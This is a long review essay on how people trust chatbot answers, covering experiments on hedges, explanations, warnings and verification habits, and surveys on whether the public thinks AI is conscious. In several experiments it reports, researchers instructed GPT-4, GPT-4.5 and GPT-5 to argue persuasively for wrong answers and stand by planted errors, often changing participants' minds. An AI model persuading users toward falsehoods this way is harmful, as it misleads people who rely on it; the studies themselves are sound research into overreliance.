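*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedges on questions harder than trivia, giving 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that few laypeople could answer. Three groups saw real answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, collected in July 2023, of which four were right and four wrong. One group saw the answers without hedges. For the other two, half the answers opened with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but...") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but..."). A fourth group got no AI answers, and nearly all of them searched the internet instead.

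| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no hedges | 80.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI, first-person hedges | 74.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| AI, impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

First-person hedges reduced agreement with the AI and raised overall accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects in the same direction, which could have been due to chance. People without AI still did far better than any other group on the questions the AI got wrong.

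The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether the answer was right. Hedges helped anyway because half the answers were wrong and participants had been accepting most of them. In a chatbot that is usually right, random hedges would fall mainly on right answers, where they can lead people away from the correct answer. Among people who saw impersonal hedges, 83% gave the correct answer when the AI was right but hedged, compared with 95% when it was right and unhedged. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system again, which gives a company a commercial reason to leave them out.

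A hedge at the start of an answer doesn't tell the reader which part is doubtful. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested more precise markings with 192 people and a similar set of medical questions. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each reasoning step, a third saw individual words shaded by how uncertain the model was about them, and a fourth saw no marking.

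None of the markings made people more accurate. Shading individual words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. The other two markings barely changed agreement but made people less confident in their own answers. Scores for each step also led people to look things up less.

The word-level result may stem from what the shading measures, which is how probable each word was as the next piece of text. A word can have a low probability because a synonym would have fit equally well, even when the sentence states a plain fact. Kim and colleagues note more generally that such probabilities may not match what users mean by uncertainty. Readers may also have taken a detailed display as a sign of a careful system. We can't tell from the experiment, because the three markings differed in both how the researchers calculated the scores and how they displayed them. The scores came from GPT-4o mini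 and were often too confident, so the experiment is a fair test of what users might see today, but we can learn little from it about what accurate markings could do.

### Explanations of wrong answers

On average, explanations do help people judge whether claims are true. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each, half of them true and all written to be hard to check. People who saw only the claims got 59% right. Those who also read an explanation by GPT-3.5 got 74% right, about the same as those who read Wikipedia passages instead (73%), but they took one minute per claim while the Wikipedia readers took two and a half.

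The averages include the 22% of claims for which the explanation was wrong. On those claims, people who had read the explanation were right only 35% of the time, compared with 49% for people who saw no evidence and 54% for those with Wikipedia passages. Participants spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests that the errors didn't make them suspicious. Each group had only 16 people, so the exact figures are uncertain, but Kim and colleagues' larger experiment found an effect in the same direction.

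Readers who caught a wrong explanation most often did so by noticing that it contradicted itself. In one case, GPT-3.5 called a claim about a man's death and burial false, then gave details that confirmed it. If models contradicted themselves less, they would give fewer wrong answers, but readers would also lose the clue they used most.

Si and colleagues also tried showing participants arguments for and against each claim. Where the ordinary explanation had been wrong, this raised accuracy from 35% to 56%, but where it had been right, accuracy fell from 87% to 73%. Participants had to decide which argument was better, and GPT-3.5 could argue persuasively for a false claim. To support one about a baseball manager, it stated that he ranked third in career wins, when he ranked fifth.

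Believing a wrong answer to a medical question could do serious harm. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) had participants rate doctors' answers to medical questions and an AI system's answers, some of them inaccurate. Participants could not tell which answers came from doctors. They rated the inaccurate AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and slightly higher on average, though that small difference could be due to chance. The study measured how much participants trusted the answers, not whether they relied on them.

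### Is it the fluency, or is there nothing else to judge by?

One explanation for these results is that people take fluency as a sign of knowledge. This is reasonable with other people, because someone who can explain a collision between two carts clearly and at length usually knows some physics. A simpler explanation is that non-experts can't judge the content and follow the chatbot because it probably knows more than they do. If so, they would follow it even if it wrote less fluently.

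The simpler explanation accounts for much of this belief, but not all of it, since changes of wording alone affected belief in the experiments on length and hedging. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, seeing the AI's answers raised agreement with them by about 22 points, and first-person hedges on half the answers reduced that increase by only six points. Si and colleagues' participants gave both reasons when asked why they had believed a wrong explanation. Some said it looked convincing, especially when it quoted Wikipedia, and others said they knew nothing about the topic and so trusted ChatGPT.

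Believing a fluent answer is often sensible for someone who knows nothing about the topic. GPT-3.5's explanations were right 78% of the time and participants scored 74%, so they would have done better by accepting every explanation.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence on both explanations, using GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. The researchers instructed the model to argue for an assigned answer, true or false, as persuasively as it could. The experiments therefore tested deliberate persuasion, and a chatbot that is honestly mistaken might be less convincing.

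In one experiment, a model sent some participants a single line stating which answer was correct and held a conversation with others. On the last question, it always contradicted an answer that the participant had got right and was very sure of. It changed the minds of 17% of those who saw the single line and 42% of those who had the conversation. Both groups knew equally little, so the difference must have come from the arguments and the manner of the conversation. Many of the confident right answers may have been lucky, though, since students in a trial run got 47% of these questions right, no better than guessing.

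The same experiments support the simpler explanation. The less sure participants were of their own answer, the more easily the model persuaded them. On questions they were very unsure about, a true argument worked no better than a false one. When they had firmer views, they could tell the two apart somewhat. In conversations without feedback, the model persuaded them 81% of the time when it argued for a true answer and 48% when it argued for a false one. With the bare line the figures were 25% and 32%, so participants seem to have responded to the content of the arguments as well as their length or polish. This comparison was exploratory, and the true arguments came from an adviser that had been right throughout, which may have added to its influence.

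Steyvers and colleagues found less evidence that knowledge protects people from believing wrong answers. Participants who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a subject were no better at judging GPT-3.5's answers on it than those who didn't. But people are often poor judges of their own expertise, and few of these participants expected to do well on the exam questions. An experiment with specialists might get a different result.

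In the last of Jones and colleagues' experiments, some participants discussed the questions with a human adviser who had the same instructions as GPT-5. On the first question where adviser and participant disagreed, human advisers prevailed 50% of the time and GPT-5 83%. On the final question, human advisers succeeded about twice as often with true answers (65%) as with false ones (33%), while the figures for GPT-5 were 78% and 63%. People apparently tend to defend falsehoods badly, which is why a person's fluency is some evidence that they are right. GPT-5 defended falsehoods nearly as well as truths, although the experiment was too small to show that it really differed from people in this. Its messages were also about four times as long as the human advisers', and participants found it more likeable, so better arguments may not be the only reason it was more persuasive.

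The two explanations therefore work best together. People who lack knowledge of a subject depend on the chatbot, and the length and tone of its answers then affect how strongly they believe them. Someone who knows the subject can also judge an answer by other things and give its wording less weight.

Feedback can partly make up for a lack of knowledge. When Jones and colleagues told participants the correct answer after each conversation, the model changed 67% of minds on the last question if it had been right four times before, and 21% if it had been wrong four times. Without feedback the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. In an earlier experiment without feedback, participants rated the adviser that had always been wrong as less accurate than the one that had always been right, but the two persuaded nearly equal shares of them on the last question, 89% and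 90%. Outside experiments, people mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know, and nobody tells them the correct answer right afterwards. Someone who takes a chatbot's advice about a job application may wait weeks for the result, and even then can't tell whether the advice affected it.

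## When do users check a chatbot's answer?

Users who aren't told the right answer can usually look it up. They may doubt an answer and use it anyway, or check it and still miss an error. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) therefore distinguish skepticism (suspecting that an answer may be wrong), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance. Nearly all the studies they reviewed measured reliance, but few measured skepticism or verification directly.

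### Who checks

For *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne recorded how people checked a chatbot's answers. They paid 199 people to answer six multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Each question appeared with the chatbot's answer, which was right for three randomly chosen questions and wrong for the other three. Participants could ask the chatbot further questions, press a button that opened a Google search, or use any other source. A browser extension logged the pages they opened.

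Most participants opened web pages other than AI tools either on every question or on none. Of the 199, 82 did so on all six questions, 63 on none, and 54 on some. The 63 include the 13% of all participants who consulted nothing at all, not even the chatbot or another AI tool.

Some participants were far more likely than others to open a web page, but the rate barely varied from question to question. Participants were no more likely to open a page when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right.

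More trusting participants were less likely to open outside pages and more likely to ask the chatbot follow-up questions. But the researchers measured trust after the task, so checking may have affected trust. Someone who looked up every answer could have learned that this chatbot was often wrong. Participants who knew more AI terms, such as "token" and "hallucination", checked about as often as the others but did better when the chatbot was wrong.

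In written comments, 115 participants said they checked only under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong. That is about twice the number who opened web pages selectively, though some of the rest may have used AI tools selectively. Jones and colleagues also found that people who scored high on "need for cognition", a liking for effortful thought, were best at resisting the model's persuasion.

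People may also check less because having an answer in front of them keeps them from noticing that they don't know it themselves. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that AI advice made people less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice was wrong and the researchers rewarded accuracy.

Yazan and colleagues' figures probably overstate how often people check a chatbot's answers in everyday use. Participants knew the extension was recording them, and every page had a search button. Most people who started the survey left when they learned they had to install the extension. The researchers also removed anyone who agreed with the chatbot on all six questions and finished in under five minutes, which probably excluded some of the people who check least.

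### Which kind of checking helps?

The table shows how several factors affected participants' odds of choosing the right answer. The values are converted from the coefficients in *The Decision to Verify*. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so doubling them raises a 50% chance to 67%. A value below 1 means participants did worse. Except for warm style, each value is for an increase of one standard deviation in the factor.

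| | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| More trust in chatbots | 1.7* | 0.7* |
| Thinking the question harder for the chatbot | 0.2* | 2.5* |
| Opening more AI pages | 1.7* | 1.1 |
| Opening more ordinary web pages | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Warm instead of neutral style | 1.9 | 0.7 |

*Unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.05).

Across all six questions, accuracy rose with the number of AI pages people opened, but not with the number of ordinary web pages. Yazan and colleagues therefore suggest checking a chatbot's answer with other AI tools. Their data support this advice only weakly. People who used more AI tools did better overall, but a given person did no better on questions where they used more tools than usual, so people who consult several AI tools may simply be better at such questions. The table also shows a clear benefit only when the chatbot was already right.

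The test put web search at an unusual disadvantage because it used questions on which online sources conflict and took the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results. One question was which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity, after Brazil. The right answer was Colombia, but a Wikipedia list ranks Venezuela higher, so a participant who looked it up could easily have found support for the chatbot's mistake. Web search would probably do better on facts that sources agree about.

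Participants did better on questions where they sent the chatbot more messages than usual. This chatbot could search the web again when asked, so a follow-up question could lead it to correct an earlier mistake.

### Warmth and agreement with wrong answers

In one experiment, participants were randomly assigned to a neutral chatbot or a warm one. Both gave the same answers, but the warm one opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to talk more. Participants' odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm chatbot (coefficient 0.72, p = 0.030). For an otherwise typical participant, the estimates imply that the probability of agreeing rose from about a third to about a half.

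Warmth probably made people agree more with the chatbot whether it was right or wrong. Yazan and colleagues emphasise the increase in agreement with wrong answers, but the effect on agreement with right answers was almost as large (0.66) and just missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people checked the chatbot's answers, and only seven participants mentioned it in their comments. The researchers call its influence indirect and suggest that it sways people choosing between conflicting sources, though they did not test this. Warmth also didn't clearly reduce accuracy on the questions the chatbot got wrong. Each question had four options, so people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still pick another wrong one.

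### What overreliance looks like

Page visits don't show how people use an answer. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing and copying of 77 people from two universities. Participants used a GPT-4 chatbot to rank 15 items for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarise a 700-word scientific article, and plan a trip to Copenhagen.

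The researchers planted a wrong ranking, 11 altered facts in the summary and 20 false travel details, and told the model to defend them. For the summary and the trip, they scored overreliance by counting the planted errors left in each participant's final work. For the ranking, they compared each person's performance with and without the chatbot. They then grouped similar stretches of activity, each lasting 10 to 60 seconds, and looked for groups that were associated with high or low scores.

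In the trip-planning task, people who overrelied copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing the text. People with low overreliance pasted one to three times and sometimes edited the result. In this task and the summary task, they also tended to read the task page first. In the ranking task, they read the chatbot's list and then ranked the items on their own, while people who overrelied went back to the list for each item, switching windows three or four times in ten seconds. In the summary task, people with low overreliance made small, precise edits, while those who overrelied scrolled quickly and pasted long passages.

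Some people who overrelied had doubts. Nine participants in the ranking task paused, questioned the chatbot and then tended to accept its answer. One objected that there is no air on the moon. Another wrote that they had discussed their disagreement with the chatbot and "it convinced me". Questioning the chatbot seems to have helped in Yazan and colleagues' experiment, but Liu and colleagues had instructed their chatbot to stand by its errors. Asking a chatbot to justify its answer is a useful check only if it can detect and acknowledge a mistake.

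These patterns may indicate overreliance but do not prove it. Most of them appeared in only one task, and the time limits encouraged haste. Someone who pasted whole paragraphs from an accurate chatbot would have behaved the same way and produced good work. Liu and colleagues suggest that software could use such patterns to prompt people to check the chatbot's answers, but they say they have too little data to build a reliable detector.

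### Tools that make checking easier

Developers can also show users evidence alongside an answer. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to judge AI-generated answers about three articles on wildlife conservation. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group was given the full article, another was given three passages that a search program picked from it, and a third was given an AI-generated explanation.

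| | Full article | Passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (approximate) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Right answers rejected (approximate) | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Trust in the AI that wrote the answers (1–7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The approximate rows are calculated from the accuracy and acceptance rates. Overall accuracy was similar in the three groups, and the differences could be due to chance. But people given AI explanations accepted more than half of the wrong answers and were as confident in their judgments as everyone else. Explanations made the most difference for lists and summaries, which are harder to check than a single fact such as where a study took place.

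However, the researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer, when they had actually asked it to justify the answer, right or wrong. It sometimes pointed out the error anyway, but an AI asked to find mistakes might have helped more. The experiment is therefore better evidence about explanations that defend an answer than about explanations that check it. Users often get the first kind when they ask a chatbot why it said something.

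People can also take agreement between sources as proof that advice is right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI system that assessed both photos and written specifications. When participants could see that the two assessments agreed, they followed the advice more often, although it was no more likely to be right in those cases. Seeing that the assessments disagreed did not change how often they followed it.

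Links to sources are more promising because they make checking quicker. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, while explanations increased reliance on right and wrong answers alike. But users have to notice or follow the links. Yazan and colleagues' chatbot gave links with its answers, yet it had linked to only 1% of the ordinary web pages that participants opened.

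### Do warnings work?

ChatGPT displays the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested this notice on 186 medical students, who chose between two diagnoses in each of three ambiguous cases. They then read feedback under ChatGPT's name that argued for the other diagnosis. Students switched 15.9% of the time with the notice and 15.3% without it. They gave the advice only about half as much weight as people typically gave advice in earlier experiments, so the warning may have had little trust to reduce.

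A longer warning can lower people's trust in AI-generated information without making them resist a particular falsehood. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with a total of 1,223 US adults. The researchers used ChatGPT to make a misleading article in favour of trickle-down economics (the idea that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone), and most participants read it. Some first read a passage explaining that AI systems can repeat human biases and invent facts. Afterwards, everyone rated their trust in AI-generated information and their agreement with statements about the theory.

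In both experiments, the warning passage lowered people's trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence on their opinions. In the first experiment, ChatGPT's standard notice had no detectable effect on trust or on the article's influence. In the second, a correction after the article, which said that fact-checkers had found some of its arguments misleading, reduced its influence. Among people who read both the warning and the correction, the article had no detectable influence.

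Spearing and colleagues suggest that the warned readers didn't know enough economics to find the flaws, and a general warning doesn't identify which of the article's statements are false. But the result doesn't prove that such warnings are useless. In the second experiment, warned readers agreed slightly less with the article's claims, although the difference could have been due to chance, and the warning's effect was not significantly smaller than the correction's. The experiments also measured opinions rather than checking, so they can't show whether a warning would have led readers to look something up.

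More training may not be enough either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those who received suggestions with planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received correct ones. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped.

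Warnings may be less effective when a chatbot answers questions for an organisation, such as an airline or a hospital. A customer has little reason to look elsewhere for an airline's own rules, and the company that posts a disclaimer may also advertise its chatbot as reliable. In a 2024 case that Blanchard and colleagues discuss, Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate entity. The tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline responsible for the chatbot's misleading information, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website.

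Blanchard and colleagues found few direct studies of such chatbots, so most of their evidence comes from search, quizzes and simulated advice. General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. Telling people where a system tends to fail looked more promising, and in one study it helped them catch errors in three kinds of task. No study in the review compared risky content with safer content, so it is unclear whether people check more carefully when they know a subject is error-prone.

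### When rejecting the answer is the mistake

A warning that made people reject more answers would also make them reject more correct ones. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment with 400 people in which a disclaimer and two other measures reduced overreliance in at least some cases, but generally did not make people better at deciding when to rely on the AI.

In Mishra and colleagues' used-car experiment, the AI was right 75% of the time. If a participant couldn't tell good advice from bad, about three-quarters of the advice they rejected would have been correct.

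People's reasons for rejecting AI advice include confidence in their own ability and a belief that the system's advice is inferior (Raees and Papangelis). In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, participants who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were better at rejecting wrong answers but also rejected many right ones, and they were slightly less accurate overall. Participants who trusted the chatbot accepted more right answers but also more wrong ones. These two effects roughly cancelled out because the chatbot was wrong half the time. With a more accurate chatbot, trusting participants would have done better overall.

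Chatbots are becoming more accurate on questions like these. Yazan and colleagues planned to take all their questions from a collection that two models had both answered badly. Newer models got most of those right, so the researchers had to write five of the six questions themselves.

To see what happens as the AI's accuracy rises, suppose that 95% of its answers in Irons and colleagues' study had been right, and that each group had caught wrong answers and rejected right ones at the same rates as before. People with the full article would then have judged about 90% of the answers correctly, and people with passages about 84%. People with AI explanations were the worst at catching errors, but they would have scored highest, at about 95%, the same as someone who accepted every answer without reading it.

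People would probably accept more answers as they saw the AI succeed, so the real losses might be smaller. Every mistake also lowers accuracy by the same amount, but following one wrong instruction about a medicine can do more harm than rejecting many correct ones.

Finding each error also takes longer when errors are rarer. At the full-article group's speed and detection rate, finding one wrong answer would take about three and a half minutes if 30% of answers were wrong, but about 21 minutes if 5% were. That may be worthwhile for a drug dose or a legal citation, but few people would spend that long checking recipes.

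## How many people believe that chatbots have minds, and has mass adoption changed that?

Two surveys of Americans seem to conflict. In mid-2023 the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 US adults about ChatGPT, and two thirds attributed some degree of consciousness to it. But only about 17% of US adults think any current AI is sentient, according to *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026) by Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research organisation that has asked this question since 2021.

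Press coverage favored the larger figure. Live Science's headline, *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*, is typical, and a University of Waterloo announcement quoted Colombatto as saying that "for most of the general public, AI consciousness is already a reality". The survey doesn't support a claim that strong, although its figures are sound. The two surveys differ mainly in what they asked and which answers they counted.

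### Two thirds or one in six?

Colombatto and Fleming had people rate ChatGPT from 1 to 100. A follow-up, *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025), used the same scale, on which 1 meant that ChatGPT "clearly does not have conscious experiences" and 100 meant that it clearly does. Everyone who chose 2 or more in the first study counted towards the two thirds, including anyone who chose 5 to mean "almost certainly not". Caviola (2025), in *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI*, points out that the median rating was only 16.

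In its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, Sentience Institute asks people whether any existing robots or AIs are sentient. In 2023, 18.8% said yes, 42.2% said no and 39.0% were not sure (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025, *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*). Someone who would choose 10 on a 100-point scale is unlikely to say yes to this question. If we count everyone who didn't say no, the AIMS figure rises to 58%, which is not far from two thirds.

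A third way of asking is to have people estimate a probability. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked a representative sample of 825 US adults how likely it was that AI systems already had subjective experience. They defined this as having a point of view of one's own, with perceptions and with feelings such as pleasure and pain. The median estimate was 5%.

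The table compares only results from 2024, to limit the effect of changes over time. Two of the samples came from Prolific, an online platform where people take part in paid studies.

| Question | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How conscious is ChatGPT, from 1 to 100? | 410 people on Prolific, July–August | 57% chose more than 1; median 6, mean 22 |
| How likely is it that AI has subjective experience now? | Representative sample, May | Median 5%, mean 16% |
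| Is any current AI sentient? | 1,099 people, representative sample, November–December | 17% yes, 38% not sure, 45% no |
| Is any current AI sentient? | 1,510 people on Prolific, November–December | 11% yes, 25% not sure, 64% no |

The last two rows come from *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026), which put the AIMS questions to both kinds of sample at the same time. The rows show that uncertainty can't account for the whole difference between the scale and the yes-or-no question. On Prolific, 57% of people rated ChatGPT above the minimum, but only 36% answered "yes" or "not sure" when asked whether any AI was sentient. So about a fifth of people on Prolific would probably say "no" to a direct question but still choose a number above the lowest on a scale. This estimate is rough, because the scale asked about consciousness, the direct question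 asked about sentience, and different people answered each. But "any AI" includes ChatGPT, which should have made "yes" more common in the AIMS question, not less.

In the first two rows the mean is much higher than the median because most people gave very low numbers and a minority gave high ones. Neither mean is the share of people who believe. Dreksler and colleagues would have got a mean of 16% if everyone had thought there was a 16% chance that AI was conscious, in which case nobody would have believed it was, or if 16% of people had been certain and everyone else had ruled it out. The actual answers were somewhere in between.

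Dreksler and colleagues also surveyed 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was 1%, so at least half of those who answered this question gave a probability of 1% or more. If we counted every answer above the minimum, the method behind the "two thirds" headlines, we would report that about half of AI researchers, or more, attribute some possibility of consciousness to current AI, but few people would take that as evidence that researchers think chatbots are conscious.

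The same caution applies to the largest survey to use the 1-to-100 scale, conducted in Poland. *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?* reports that 74% of 1,736 people attributed at least minimal consciousness to ChatGPT. Older and more educated people were slightly more sceptical, and people on the political right slightly less. The result suggests that Americans aren't alone in being reluctant to choose the lowest number, but it doesn't show that three quarters of Poles believe ChatGPT has experiences.

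Researchers disagree about how to interpret these ratings. The review *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* cites Colombatto and Fleming's survey as evidence that people attribute too much consciousness to chatbots, while Caviola cites it as evidence of scepticism. The low median supports Caviola's interpretation for the typical respondent. The review's concern applies to the minority who gave high ratings, and even a small minority of American adults is millions of people.

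### Less than an ant

A rating of 16 out of 100 is hard to interpret without the same people's ratings of other things. Caviola describes a study with Ali Ladak in which participants rated how far ChatGPT, an ant, a chimpanzee and a human had real feelings, desires and other mental states. They also rated Emma, an imaginary AI in the year 2200. They read that they had spent an hour on a video call with Emma, who was warm, friendly and indistinguishable from a person, and that experts unanimously agreed that Emma had real feelings. Even so, 70% attributed more sentience to the ant than to Emma. When participants read that Emma was a digital copy of a human brain, Emma's average rating only matched the ant's.

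Caviola concludes from this and earlier research that people attribute much less sentience to AI than to humans and other mammals, and usually less than to insects. The earlier research includes the survey by Gray and colleagues, whose respondents thought a sociable robot had about as much capacity for experience as a dead person.

Comparisons like these may lower the ratings. In an experiment by Allen and Caviola, participants gave a chatbot an average of 9.5 before interacting with it, on a scale where 100 meant a capacity to suffer comparable to a human's. People who think of a human at the top of the scale probably rate a chatbot lower than people who see only the words "clearly has conscious experiences" there.

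Answers also depend on whether the question is abstract or describes a particular AI. Among people who had read about Emma, 44% said that AI could never have feelings, while only 24% in the 2023 AIMS data thought sentient AI was impossible. The two samples differed, so the wording may not explain the entire gap, but a vivid description evidently didn't make people more open to the idea. Caviola suggests that people may struggle to imagine how convincing such an AI would be. Many participants instead cited Emma's lack of a biological body or brain.

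Dreksler and colleagues' survey shows how much the answer format can matter. Some respondents had to name the year by which the chance of AI having subjective experience would reach 90%, and their median answer was 2075. Others estimated the chance for given years, and their median for 2100 was only 60%. The first group could not answer "never", although in a separate question the public's median estimate was a 25% chance that AI would never have subjective experience. Someone who believes that can't consistently name a year by which the chance reaches 90%, because it can't rise above 75%.

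### Five surveys since 2021

No single survey can therefore establish how many people believe that chatbots have minds. As with the polls on trust, comparing a survey with its own earlier rounds is more informative. AIMS is the best source for this because it began a year before ChatGPT launched. It surveyed 1,232 US adults in November and December 2021, 1,169 in April and May 2023, 1,099 in November and December 2024, 1,151 in November 2025 and 1,344 in November 2026. Each round used a new sample, which the researchers matched to the population by age, sex, region, ethnicity, income and education.

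The share of respondents who said some AI was sentient was 18% in 2021, 19% in 2023 and 17% in both 2024 and 2026. Allowing for sampling error of about three points, the change from 2021 to 2026 could be between a four-point fall and a two-point rise. Over the same period, chatbots like ChatGPT went from being unavailable to the public to being used by about half of American adults.

The 18% from 2021 can't have been a response to today's chatbots. The AIMS question covers "any" existing robot or AI, and the survey's definition lists "virtual copies of human brains" as an example. Respondents who said yes may have been thinking of a robot they had seen in a video or a secret system in a laboratory. The question is useful for tracking general beliefs about AI, but it is an imprecise measure of what people think about the chatbot they use.

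AIMS respondents also rate how much current AIs have each of four mental capacities, on a scale from 0 to 100. In 2023, a separate sample of 1,099 people answered the same questions, but about large language models.

| Average rating (0–100) | AIs in general, 2021 | AIs in general, 2023 | Large language models, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking analytically | 62.7 | 67.1 | 57.7 |
| Being rational | 51.4 | 53.8 | 48.0 |
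| Experiencing emotions | 34.3 | 36.8 | 32.7 |
| Having feelings | 33.7 | 36.5 | 31.9 |

All four ratings of AIs in general rose between 2021 and 2023. By 2026 the ratings for emotions and feelings had fallen back to their 2021 level, and Sentience Institute reports that people also felt less socially connected to AI.

The rise was small. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023), the first report on the 2023 data, compared 93 measures with 2021 and found significant changes in only nine. One of these was mind perception, mainly because more people thought that AI could think analytically. Anthis and colleagues later reported all four increases as significant. But their figures imply that the increases for emotions and feelings were only about two standard errors, which is close to the usual threshold for significance. Four similar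 questions in the same survey, including whether the average robot has consciousness, showed no significant change. Some of the rise and fall may therefore be due to chance.

If the fall was real, most of it seems to have happened by the end of 2024. The average of the four ratings was about 46 in 2021, 49 in spring 2023 and 46 again in late 2024. This average combines ratings of thinking and feeling, so it can't show which fell first.

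Answers about ChatGPT alone show a similar decline. When Colombatto and colleagues repeated the 1-to-100 question 13 months after the original survey, the share who chose the lowest number had risen from 33% to 43%, and the median had dropped from 16 to 6. Chance would not easily produce a ten-point difference in samples of this size. The second study also included a quiz with advice that participants believed came from ChatGPT, but this can't explain the drop, because participants who took the quiz first gave, if anything, higher ratings than those who took it afterwards.

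One of several possible reasons for such a decline is that people were picturing different machines, even if nobody changed their mind about any particular one. In 2021 the words "robots/AIs" may have reminded people of the androids in films, whereas by 2024 many would have thought of ChatGPT. In 2023, people's ratings for the emotions and feelings of large language models were four to five points lower than for AIs in general. If "AI" has increasingly come to mean chatbots, that alone could have cancelled out a rise of two or three points. This doesn't explain Colombatto and colleagues' result, because they asked about ChatGPT both times.

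Another possibility is that people have become less willing to credit AI with feelings as they have grown more worried about it. Janet Pauketat, who led the AIMS project, thinks people are reacting against giving moral consideration to sentient AIs "as if they were already here". The share who agreed that sentient AIs would deserve respect fell from 75% in 2021 to 64% in 2026, and support for welfare standards to protect them fell from 59% to 51%. But these questions were about how people should treat a sentient AI, so someone's answers could change without any change in whether they think ChatGPT has feelings.

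### From computer to assistant

A much larger study seems to contradict this picture. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked people "What is the best metaphor for how AI works?" and analysed 11,790 answers. They recruited about 1,000 Americans a month on Prolific, collecting 12 months of data between May 2023 and August 2024. They found that the metaphors became 34% more human-like and 41% warmer over that time.

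The study is based on the idea that a metaphor might reveal an attitude that a direct question would miss, because people may struggle to put their view of AI into words or may not be aware of it. In the politeness experiments of the 1990s, for example, participants denied treating the computer politely when they had just done so.

Cheng and colleagues sorted most of the answers into 20 groups. The most common were a tool (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%) and a robot (8%). Others compared AI to a teacher (3%), a friend (2%), a god (1%) or a thief (0.5%).

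To measure how human-like each metaphor was, they used a method called AnthroScore. It relies on a language model that can fill in a missing word in a sentence. In "AI is a teacher", the method hides "AI" and has the model estimate how probable different pronouns are in its place. "He is a teacher" and "She is a teacher" are much more natural sentences than "It is a teacher", so the metaphor counts as human-like. The score for a thing $x$ in a sentence $s$ is

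$$A(s_x) = \log \frac{P(\text{he}) + P(\text{she})}{P(\text{it})}$$

where each $P$ is the model's probability for that pronoun. Suppose that for "AI is a teacher" the model gave "he" a probability of 0.30, "she" 0.20 and "it" 0.05. The ratio would be 0.50 to 0.05, or 10, and its natural logarithm is about 2.3. For "AI is a calculator", the probabilities might be 0.01, 0.01 and 0.60, which gives about −3.4. Any score above zero means that a human pronoun is more likely than "it". Cheng and colleagues counted every metaphor with a score above zero as human-like and tracked the share of such metaphors from month to month. When someone answered with only a noun, such as "a teacher", they added "AI is" in front of it.

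They measured warmth and competence differently. They used a second language model to convert each metaphor, along with 6,180 words that earlier research had linked to high or low warmth or competence, into lists of numbers that represent meaning. Phrases with similar meanings have similar numbers. Subtracting the average of the cold words from the average of the warm words gives a direction from cold to warm. A metaphor's warmth score, from −1 to 1, is how closely it lines up with that direction. Competence is scored the same way.

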